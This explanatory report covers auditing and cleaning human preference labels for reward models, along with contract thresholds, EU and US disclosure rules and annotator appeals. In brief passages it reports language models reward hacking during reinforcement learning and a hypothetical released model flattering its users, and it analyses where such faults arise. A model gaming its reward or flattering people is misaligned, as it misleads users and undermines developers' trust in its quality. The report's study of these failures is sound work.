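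*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared hard and soft labels for reward models and found neither consistently more accurate. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref data scored 75.9% on the benchmark RewardBench with hard labels, taken from majority votes, and 71.7% with soft labels. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, it scored 57.1% with hard labels and 59.3% with soft labels. With HelpSteer3 data, soft labels did slightly better on both benchmarks.

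Majority-vote and soft labels gave similar results when the reward models only had to pick the best of several responses. The difference was clearer when Fang and colleagues used the reward models for reinforcement learning. The language model's responses soon got worse with the majority-vote reward model, while they held up better with the soft-label one. The researchers attribute the decline to reward hacking, in which a language model finds responses that score well without being better. Another reward model judged the quality of the responses in this test, so people might judge them differently.

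Another way to use every vote is to weight annotators by their estimated reliability, as Dawid and Skene's method does. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) found that discarding weak judges can be a mistake. On four benchmarks with known answers, the full panel of AI judges gave better probability estimates than the five most accurate judges after Li calibrated both panels on labeled examples. Even a judge who is right only 30% of the time is informative, because the developer can reverse the verdict. Without known answers, however, reliability weighting would treat an annotator with unusual tastes as a bad judge.

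### Does higher agreement make better training data?

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this on OpenAI's summarization data. They built four training sets, each of 2,000 comparisons that had more than one label: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a spread of agreement levels, and a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other comparisons. The set with a spread of agreement levels gave the highest accuracy, and the lowest-agreement set did worst.

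They also measured how well each model's scores matched experts' ratings of news summaries (rank correlations, where 1 is a perfect match).

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

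The spread did best on coherence and relevance but poorly on factual consistency. The random sample had a similar mix of agreement levels, yet its correlation for consistency was twice as high. Much of the variation between sets may therefore be due to chance.

Gooding and Mansoor then used the reward models to train a small summarizer. The reward model trained on the highest-agreement comparisons was accurate on the test comparisons, but using it did not improve the summarizer on two of three measures of overlap with reference summaries. Gooding and Mansoor suspect that reward models learn superficial features from easy comparisons.

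A training set made up entirely of near-even splits is clearly poor because its labels are close to coin flips, but this doesn't justify deleting such comparisons from a larger dataset. The set with a spread of agreement levels included some of them and performed best, and OpenAI's team had found that dropping uncertain labels from this data hurt performance. All four sets were also the same size, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of losing data through deletion.

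### Random and systematic errors

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped random labels in four preference datasets and found little effect on reward models until 30% to 40% of labels were flipped. With 30% flipped, the models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy. These percentages overstate the models' robustness because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. If a model's best accuracy was 70%, keeping 79% of it leaves about 55%, which reduces its advantage over guessing from 20 points to about 5.

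Random flips weaken a preference without reversing it. If 80% of labels favor A and 30% of all labels then flip at random, 62% still favor A, and the reward gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.49. Shen and colleagues likewise saw predictions move toward 50%. Detecting the weakened preference takes at least six times as many labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that its scaling trend persisted even when noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, and suggests that more comparisons help average out the noise.

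Systematic errors do not average out. If 60% of annotators favor padded responses against the guideline, more labels only reinforce the reward model's bias toward padding. Real errors are also less evenly spread than random flips. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. Some researchers now simulate patterned errors too. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), for example, flips labels according to response length.

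More data also helps only if it is relevant. In one of Shen and colleagues' tests on RewardBench, training on 10,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF gave better results than training on 140,000 from Anthropic's data. Choosing pairs with dissimilar responses, which should be easier to judge, mainly helped the smallest model, so developers of larger models may gain little by replacing close pairs with clearer ones.

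Some training methods correct for random errors instead of removing them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for one, robust direct preference optimization (DPO), which assumes that each label flips with a known probability ε. For a label that favors A, the loss is

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × (loss if A is better) − ε × (loss if B is better)] / (1 − 2ε)

When a pair has several votes, this changes the target from s to (s − ε) / (1 − 2ε). With ε at 0.2, a three-to-two vote gives a target of 0.67, and a four-to-one vote gives a target of 1, as if the vote were unanimous. That is right if the lone annotator made a mistake, but if 20% of annotators really hold the minority preference, the target no longer reflects it.

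*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) tested two such corrections after flipping 40% of the labels in Anthropic's data. Human judges preferred the corrected models' responses to the starting model's 67.6% and 69.0% of the time, compared with 62.6% for ordinary DPO. The test had only 100 prompts, so the differences could be due to chance. Another method, *PLC-DPO* (2026), corrects individual labels during training and can treat an ambiguous pair as a tie, which suits disputes over taste better than flipping the label.

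### Cleaning with reward models

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) checked Anthropic's labels against eight public reward models in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* All eight models disagreed with the annotator's choice on 7% of comparisons, and five to seven disagreed on another 19%. Three people then reviewed 160 comparisons and could also answer "both are good" or "both are bad." Of the labels that all eight models disagreed with and the reviewers overruled, 64% were plain mistakes. In the harmlessness data, reviewers often found both responses bad.

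The researchers therefore flipped labels that no reward model supported, removed harmlessness comparisons whose labels were supported by one to three reward models, and kept the rest. A language model trained on the cleaned data won or tied against one trained on the original data on 77% of 100 prompts, with GPT-4o as judge. Because the 77% includes ties, two equally good models would also score above 50%.

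The paper also reports that accuracy rose from 72% to 83%, but it tested the original model on the original test set and the retrained model on the cleaned one. Cleaning the test set can produce most of this gain by itself. If the original model was wrong on all of the flipped comparisons (7% of the data) and right on half of the removed ones (8% of the data), it would score (72 − 4 + 7) / 92, or about 82%, on the cleaned test set without any retraining.

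*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) tested 13 cleaning methods and got the most consistent results by removing comparisons when most of a six-model committee disagreed with the label. This raised the language model's average score, as measured by a separate reward model, on all four datasets. But eight of the 13 methods lowered the score on HelpSteer2. Removing suspect comparisons beat flipping their labels in 16 of 20 matched tests. Many of the flagged comparisons that Yeh and Li read had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, and flipping the label doesn't fix a poor prompt.

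Some results of removing disputed comparisons are too erratic for data quality to explain. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the comparisons that all six models rejected cut the average score from 6.3 to 3.3, but also removing those that a majority rejected raised it to 8.5. In another test, the cleaned model won or tied 70.5% of the time even though its average score fell from 6.9 to 4.3. Developers should therefore repeat training runs and use more than one measure.

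Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, looked for contradictory labels by measuring how much showing a language model one labeled comparison changed the probability it gave to the label of a similar one. They flagged the most anomalous 5% of Anthropic's training data, and Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed that 3,873 of these comparisons were flawed. They then trained the same 9-billion-parameter model on four versions of the data.

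| Training data | Original test set | Repaired test set | The 142 flipped test labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 68.45% | 69.18% | 69.01% |
| Confirmed errors deleted | 68.76% | 69.57% | 71.83% |
| All flagged comparisons deleted | 68.79% | 69.71% | 72.54% |
| Confirmed errors flipped or deleted | 68.96% | 69.77% | 70.42% |

Repairing the test set raised the unchanged model's score by 0.73 points, more than any revision of the training data did. The largest gain in the last column, 3.5 points, amounts to five comparisons. Flipping or deleting confirmed errors gave a similar gain across five repeated runs, so the improvement is probably real, though the runs shared the first 1,000 of their 1,254 training steps. These figures measure how well the model distinguishes responses, not the quality of what it writes.

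The gains may have been small partly because most errors remained. Gemini also marked 15% of randomly chosen comparisons as errors, which would be about 24,000 in the whole dataset. But its labels are uncertain. Of the 191 errors it confirmed in the test set, only 38 were also marked as errors by both of the other language models.

### What removal takes out

A disputed or anomalous comparison may be difficult rather than mislabeled. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) ranked comparisons by how badly models trained on other data predicted their labels. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on only the easier half of one dataset raised its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 12.5% to 28.9%. Flipping suspect labels raised it only to 13.1%, which suggests that mislabeling was not the main problem.

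Larger models could use more of the hard comparisons. On another dataset, the best share of comparisons to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. A developer should mark hard comparisons instead of deleting them, because a larger model may learn from them later.

This helps to explain why experiments on filtering have produced conflicting results. Reward-model committees remove labels that other models reject, Gao and colleagues removed comparisons that were hard for the model in training, and an agreement filter removes comparisons on which annotators disagree. An agreement filter can eliminate a minority view almost completely. If 20% of annotators hold the view and five judge each comparison, the view determines the label in only about one in 1,000 of the comparisons left after a unanimity filter.

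Removing disputed comparisons can also shrink a topic's share of the dataset. Suppose political prompts make up 10% of a dataset, and annotators dispute 60% of them but only 20% of the others. Removing every disputed comparison cuts the political share to about 5%. The auditor should report how much of each topic a filter removes. Song and colleagues protected the 1.5% most isolated prompts from deletion, because a rare prompt has no close neighbors to check its label against.

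### A procedure for choosing

1. Before changing anything, the developer sets aside a random test set with at least five independent labels per comparison. Nobody cleans this set or uses it to choose a treatment.

2. If the prompt is impossible to judge or both responses are unacceptable, the developer drops the comparison and records why.

3. If the dispute turns on a fact, an expert decides without seeing the votes.

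4. If the guideline is silent or contradictory, the developer corrects it and relabels every comparison it affects.

5. If annotators change their own answers on hidden repeats, the developer adds annotators.

6. If their preferences are stable, the developer trains on the share of votes. Where values differ, the developer also keeps the identifiers and states whose values the model should follow. One option is a group of reward models trained on vote shares, as in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025).

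7. If the cause remains unknown, the share of votes is the safest default. It needs no guess about who was wrong.

The developer keeps the original labels as a separate version throughout.

### Checking the revision

To find out whether the revision helped, the developer trains one model on the original data and another on the revised data, using the same settings and several random seeds for each. If the revision removed comparisons, the developer should also train a third model on the original data with the same number of comparisons removed at random. Otherwise the developer could mistake the effect of having less data for the effect of cleaning it.

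The developer evaluates all the models on the untouched test set and reports accuracy separately for disputed and undisputed comparisons. Suppose a quarter of the test set is disputed, and accuracy rises from 80% to 83% on the undisputed part but falls from 60% to 54% on the disputed part. Overall accuracy still rises, from 75% to 75.75%. The reverse can also happen. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic comments, found that soft labels improved predictions on contested comments but worsened them on unanimous ones.

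Accuracy is too crude a measure for disputed comparisons. If A wins a vote three to two, a model that gives A a probability of 60% and one that gives it 90% both count as correct. The loss formula distinguishes them, with a loss of 0.67 for the first and 0.98 for the second.

The test also has to be large enough. If two models disagree on 10% of comparisons, detecting a two-point difference in accuracy takes about 2,000 test comparisons. If 500 of those are disputed, the smallest detectable difference on the disputed comparisons alone is about four points.

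Finally, the developer uses each reward model to train a language model and has new annotators compare the resulting models' responses without knowing which model produced them. Ties should count as half a win, so that equally good models score 50%. The annotators should not include any model that helped clean the data, because it may favor responses that match its corrections.

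## Using audit results to govern training

An audit is worth doing only if a poor result would change what the developer does next, which could happen at five points.

| Decision | Who decides | Evidence needed | After a poor result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept a vendor's delivery | Head of data | Agreement on a sample the vendor can't identify, and a count of comparisons sent, skipped and removed | The vendor relabels the batch or forfeits payment |
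| Start reward-model training | Training lead | Expert comparison, drift and causes of disagreement | Train without the affected comparisons |
| Change a guideline | Owner of the guideline | Disputes in which annotators read the rule differently | Rewrite it, run a bridging batch and relabel |
| Release a model | Release committee | Whether the human evaluation holds up with other annotators | Collect labels from a second pool |
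| Investigate a failure | Someone outside the data team | Original labels, removed labels and guideline versions | Correct the labels, or look for the fault in training |

Developers already do some of this. Lambert expects buyers to throw out a larger share of the early batches in a contract, and NVIDIA clarified its guidelines to raise agreement on HelpSteer2. The rows on release and failure are proposals.

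Timing limits what an audit can do. In Lambert's example of a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, the vendor delivers weekly batches for six weeks, and the buyer hopes to see the model improve by week four or five. A month-long audit would finish after most of the data had arrived. Waiting can also make the labels less useful, because preference labels are most useful when the responses come from the current family of models. The buyer can relabel 400 comparisons from each batch before accepting it and do the expert comparison later. If a label costs $10, relabeling 400 comparisons costs $4,000, or about 5% of the average weekly bill.

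Suppose a team is deciding whether to release a new model, and annotators prefer it to the old one in 53% of 1,000 comparisons. The standard error from sampling is 1.6 percentage points. In Jha's analysis of MultiPref, switching between expert and crowd annotators changed models' win rates by a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Combining the two gives an uncertainty of about 2.5 points, so there is roughly an 11% chance that a different pool of annotators would prefer the old model.

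An audit can also help locate the cause of a failure. Suppose a released model flatters its users. An investigator can collect comparisons in which one response was more flattering than the other. If annotators chose the more flattering response 52% of the time but the reward model favors it 80% of the time, the fault probably lies in training. If annotators chose it 80% of the time, the guideline needs a rule against flattery. Lambert notes that flattery often falls outside the criteria that buyers think to give annotators.

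### A one-page report

The people who make these decisions need the results on one page. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Item | Batch 7, general chat (invented figures) |
| --- | --- |
| Decision requested | Accept the batch and start reward-model training |
| Delivery | 10,000 comparisons sent. The vendor's 60 annotators labeled 9,700 and skipped 300 |
| Sampling | 1,300 comparisons drawn at random before labeling. 1,261 received two labels |
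| Agreement before exclusions | 71% (95% interval 67% to 75%), kappa 0.42 (0.35 to 0.49) |
| Agreement after exclusions | 72% (68% to 76%), kappa 0.44 (0.37 to 0.51), on 1,200 comparisons |
| Self-agreement | 80% (77% to 83%) on 1,200 hidden repeats |
| Expert comparison | 300 comparisons, two experts each. Experts agree with each other on 76% and with the vendor's annotators on 69%. Normalized cross-pool kappa 0.81 (0.65 to 0.97) |
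| Drift | Annotators chose the concise response on 63% of 200 tracking comparisons, against a baseline of 70%. This is within the control limits, but the cumulative sum is 12.5 and the alarm is set at 11 |
| Causes | Two reviewers read 100 disputed and 50 agreed comparisons. They marked length as a possible cause in 41% of the disputed and 18% of the agreed ones, and a checkable error in 15% and 4% |
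| Exclusions | 270 comparisons with unusable prompts, and 210 labeled by an annotator who failed known-answer questions and has appealed. Medical prompts were 6% of comparisons sent but 30% of those skipped |
| Recommendation | Accept in part. Hold back comparisons between a short and a long response until the guideline covers length. The vendor labels the 300 it skipped |
| Signatures | Auditor, head of data, date |

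The reasons to hold back part of the batch are the drift toward longer responses and the skipped medical prompts. The agreement rate alone is no reason to do so, since it matches the 72% that OpenAI's summarization team reported. The skipped comparisons hardly affect the agreement rate. If annotators had guessed on the 39 that fell in the sample, agreement before exclusions would have been 70% instead of 71%.

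Most of the remaining disagreement comes from individual annotators' inconsistency, since they disagree with themselves on 20% of comparisons and with each other on 29%. Replacing annotators who hold unusual views would therefore do little to reduce disagreement in this batch.

### Why a single minimum kappa is a poor rule

Suppose a contract requires a kappa of at least 0.40, which means 70% agreement when annotators must choose between two responses shown in random order, and the buyer measures it on 400 comparisons per batch. A vendor whose true agreement rate is 73% will pass about 92% of the time, but over six batches it has about a 40% chance of failing at least once. A vendor whose true rate is 68% will still pass about one batch in five. These figures treat the comparisons as independent, and clustering by annotator would make the test less accurate.

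A vendor can also raise measured agreement without improving the labels. If annotators agree 64% of the time when they work independently, the second annotator can raise the figure to 70% by copying the first on only one comparison in six.

A vendor can also raise measured agreement by leaving out hard comparisons. Suppose 30% of a batch consists of hard pairs, and annotators agree on 55% of those and 75% of the others. Overall agreement is 69%, so the batch fails. If the vendor returns half of the hard pairs as impossible to judge, agreement on the rest is 71.5%, and the batch passes. The developer then has fewer labels for the cases that are difficult for its model.

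The most damaging way to meet the agreement minimum is to replace judgment with a superficial cue. Suppose annotators who read carefully pick the better response 80% of the time, with independent errors. They agree on 68% of comparisons and fail. The vendor then tells them to pick the longer response, which is the better one 60% of the time. They now agree on every comparison and pass, but 40% of their labels are wrong, up from 20%. A guideline writer who rewrites rules until agreement rises can make the same substitution without intending to, as the researchers who classified violence on television did.

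### Thresholds by task

There are still strong reasons to set some threshold. Lambert describes data companies repeatedly failing to deliver what they had contracted to until the customer threatened legal or financial action. A buyer can enforce a number in a contract much more easily than a promise of "high quality". A fixed number also allows fair comparisons between batches of the same task, and it commits the developer to a standard before a training deadline creates pressure to use a poor batch.

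A contract with three outcomes instead of two can reduce false alarms. For example, the buyer could accept a batch at 70% or above, reject it below 65%, and label another 800 comparisons if the result falls in between. A vendor whose true rate is 73% would then almost never have a batch rejected outright.

The right measure depends on the task. The numbers below are proposed starting points, which a developer should adjust after a few batches. None of them comes from an established standard.

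| Task | Proposed threshold | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checkable facts | Experts overturn at most 10% of 300 random labels | Annotators can agree on a false answer |
| Tone and style | Self-agreement of at least 75%, with no minimum for agreement between annotators | People may reasonably differ |
| Harmful or safe | Annotators flag at least 80% of the responses that experts call harmful | Overall agreement is high whenever harm is rare |
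| Close pairs from one model | Agreement at most five points below the baseline for such pairs | A general minimum would penalize harder work |

Checking the harm threshold requires a large sample. If 5% of responses are harmful, finding 100 of them takes about 2,000 random responses, and an estimate based on those 100 still has a margin of error of eight percentage points. Weighted oversampling of responses that a classifier flags reduces the number needed.

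All four thresholds need a protected random sample. The developer draws it only after delivery, from everything it sent to the vendor, including skipped comparisons. Annotators at another company then label the sample, and the developer keeps the vendor from learning which comparisons are in it. The two groups of annotators can't copy each other because they have no contact, and skipped comparisons stay in the calculation. If the vendor reports 70% agreement among its own annotators but they agree with the outside annotators only 60% of the time, the developer should find out why before paying. Copying is one explanation, but the two companies may also have trained their annotators differently. An expert check of the same sample would show whether both groups relied on a cue such as response length.

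When someone wants to waive a threshold, the developer should allow it, but require a written reason and the signature of a person who is not responsible for the training schedule.

### What European law requires

The EU AI Act has one set of rules for high-risk systems and another for general-purpose models, such as the models behind chatbots. Among its provisions on training data and the documents that implement them, several mention annotation or labeling, but none mentions annotator agreement.

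| Text | Who it covers | Closest wording | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 10 | Providers of high-risk systems | "annotation, labelling, cleaning" | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 |
| Annex IV | Same | "labelling procedures" | Same |
| Annex XI | Providers of general-purpose models | How the provider obtained and selected data | August 2, 2025 |
| Code of practice | Providers that sign it | "methods and resources used to annotate data" | On signing |
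| Public summary template | Providers of general-purpose models | "datasets labelled by humans" | August 2, 2025 |

According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus recently moved the first application date for the high-risk AI rules from August 2026 to December 2027. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) explains that this date applies to stand-alone systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, and a later one applies to systems embedded in products.

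The European Commission's *Article 10*, in the version that includes these amendments, requires providers of high-risk systems to have suitable practices for preparing data, such as annotation. Their datasets must be free of errors "to the best extent possible". Providers must also state their assumptions about what the data measure, which comes close to the question of validity. An agreement audit would be good evidence that a provider had met these duties, but the article doesn't specify what evidence to use, so a provider could rely on expert review instead.

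The European Commission's *Annex IV* sets out the technical documentation required for the same systems, including labeling procedures and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. *TechOps* (2025) proposes templates for such documentation, to which a developer could add agreement figures.

A preference dataset for a general chatbot normally falls under the other set of rules. *Annex XI* lists what providers must document about training data, including its origin, how they cleaned it, and how they looked for bias, but has no item on annotation. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) goes further and includes a form with a field for how the provider obtained, selected, and annotated its data. The recommended length for this field is 300 words, which also has to cover any synthetic data. The form's example of a training description includes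 a dataset of human preferences, so preference labels are within its scope.

Only the EU's AI Office and national authorities can see that answer, and only after the AI Office requests it. Companies that build products on the model do not receive it. Signatories must keep old versions for ten years after the model goes on the market, which could help an investigator later. The code is voluntary, but under the European Commission's *Article 53*, providers may rely on it to show compliance. The same article exempts most open-source models from the technical documentation, unless they pose systemic risk.

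Providers give the public a shorter document, which follows the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) and covers every stage of training, including alignment. They describe human-labeled datasets they commission in a short narrative under "other sources of data". The Commission deliberately protected details of how providers curate data, as confidential business information. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for a missing or inadequate summary. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025.

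### Standards and American state laws

ISO/IEC 5259 is a voluntary series of international standards on data quality for analytics and machine learning. The published scope of Part 4, on data quality processes, includes labeling training data for supervised learning but doesn't mention annotator agreement. A provider of general-purpose models that follows the series is not presumed to comply with the AI Act, because Article 53 reserves that presumption for providers that follow European harmonized standards.

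The main American state laws on frontier AI aim to prevent catastrophes. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. The framework's required topics include risk thresholds, mitigations and the security of model weights, but not annotation or annotator agreement. New York's RAISE Act introduces similar duties on January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Duties to publish a safety framework or undergo a safety audit do not require developers to measure annotator agreement, and general wording about managing risk is too weak a basis for inferring that they do.

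### What developers disclose

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, like the later card for Opus 5, lists preference selection among crowd workers' tasks. The same paragraph covers pay and workplace safety. The card's table of contents lists more than 300 pages of evaluations and a review of training data, but no section on annotator agreement.

The earlier card for Claude 4, as quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, listed "data-labeling services and paid contractors" among the sources of training data. The corresponding sentence for Fable 5 lists only public information, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. Anthropic states in a notice that human reviewers judge multiple responses to a prompt on criteria such as quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy.

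In its public summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic mentions preference data under types of text and images, but the source of that data is unclear. In the section where the template puts human-labeled datasets, Anthropic describes only "acquired physical texts". It may have counted labels from platforms as private third-party data, which the template covers elsewhere, or the preferences may come from users' feedback or from AI.

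OpenAI's disclosures have similar limits. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave the company a score of 0 on disclosing how it acquired training data for o3 and o4-mini.

AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* project grades the European public summaries of training data. It found 80 summaries but could not find one for 46 models that seemed to need it. It gave GPT-6 Astra's summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5's a C and a D+. The summaries for two small models from the French company Pleias received an A+ for both. These grades cover all training data, so a developer could get a good one without disclosing anything about its annotators.

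A competitor could learn little from an agreement rate, a sample size and a list of exclusions, so trade secrecy is a weak reason to withhold them. Developers can publish much more than that. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA released the preference labels for HelpSteer3 along with a kappa score.

### What outside assessors can see

Independent assessors mainly examine what a finished model can do and whether it is dangerous. OpenAI says it gives outside groups early versions of its models to test for autonomy, deception, and biological and cyber capabilities.

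For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) listed what OpenAI had provided: two versions of the model, access to its unedited reasoning, a technical setup guide, and updated answers to a questionnaire. The list did not include preference labels. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published report. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR had seen internal documents, received written answers, and interviewed key employees. Assessors with such access could learn about annotation if they asked about it.

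Access terms have since loosened. In October 2026, Anthropic announced employee-like access for six METR staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors, each working within an agreed scope. Broader access makes an outside audit of preference data more feasible, but an assessor would still have to choose to do one.

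An assessor could audit agreement without a copy of the whole dataset. The developer could give it a list of anonymous comparison numbers, and the assessor would draw a random sample from the list. Its own annotators would then label those comparisons on the developer's system, under the guidelines in force at the time. The assessor could publish the agreement rate, its interval and the exclusions without revealing any prompts. The weak point of this proposal is that a developer could omit comparisons from the list. The assessor could easily check for this by comparing the list's length with the vendor's invoices.

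### Privacy and the right to contest a finding

Preference data can contain private text. According to Anthropic's summary, the company may train on chats from users who allow it. If such chats become prompts in an overlap set, another person reads them for every extra label. The developer should remove personal details before drawing the sample, or exclude those prompts and report how many it left out.

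Audits also create records about annotators. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a pseudonymous identifier is still personal data if someone can link it back to a person. A developer usually doesn't need that link, so the vendor can keep it and pass on only the identifiers. Published results can also identify people. If a report gives the self-agreement of "Finnish annotators over 60" and there were only two of them, colleagues will know who they are. Merging groups of fewer than about ten people into larger ones avoids most such cases.

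Careful annotators will sometimes fail even a good test. An annotator who has a 0.28% chance of failing each known-answer test, and takes one every two weeks, has about a 7% chance of failing at least once in a year. If one failure ends the job, about 70 of every 1,000 equally careful annotators would lose their income by chance that year.

A fair procedure would work as follows:

1. The vendor tells the annotator which test they failed and shows them the questions, which it then retires.

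2. The annotator can explain their answers. A reviewer who did not write the questions decides the appeal without knowing the annotator's identity.

3. Until then, the vendor keeps paying for completed work, and the developer sets the disputed labels aside without deleting them.

4. If the appeal succeeds, the labels return to the dataset and the vendor corrects the annotator's record.

5. The auditor counts successful appeals for each question. A question that several careful people get "wrong" probably has a bad answer key.

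Retiring questions costs money, but the auditor also learns from appeals why an annotator made a choice, which agreement statistics don't record. An annotator with a consistent minority view can explain it in an appeal before the developer mistakes it for carelessness.

Some annotators have a limited legal right to challenge decisions made about them. The General Data Protection Regulation lets people contest certain fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by December 2, 2026, gives people who work through digital labor platforms a right to an explanation and human review when a platform suspends or closes their account. Whether the directive protects a particular annotator depends on where they work and how the platform organizes the work. Many annotators live outside the EU, so their right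 to appeal would have to come from the contract between the developer and the vendor. Anthropic already uses its procurement contracts to set wellness standards for crowd workers, and a developer could similarly add an appeals clause.
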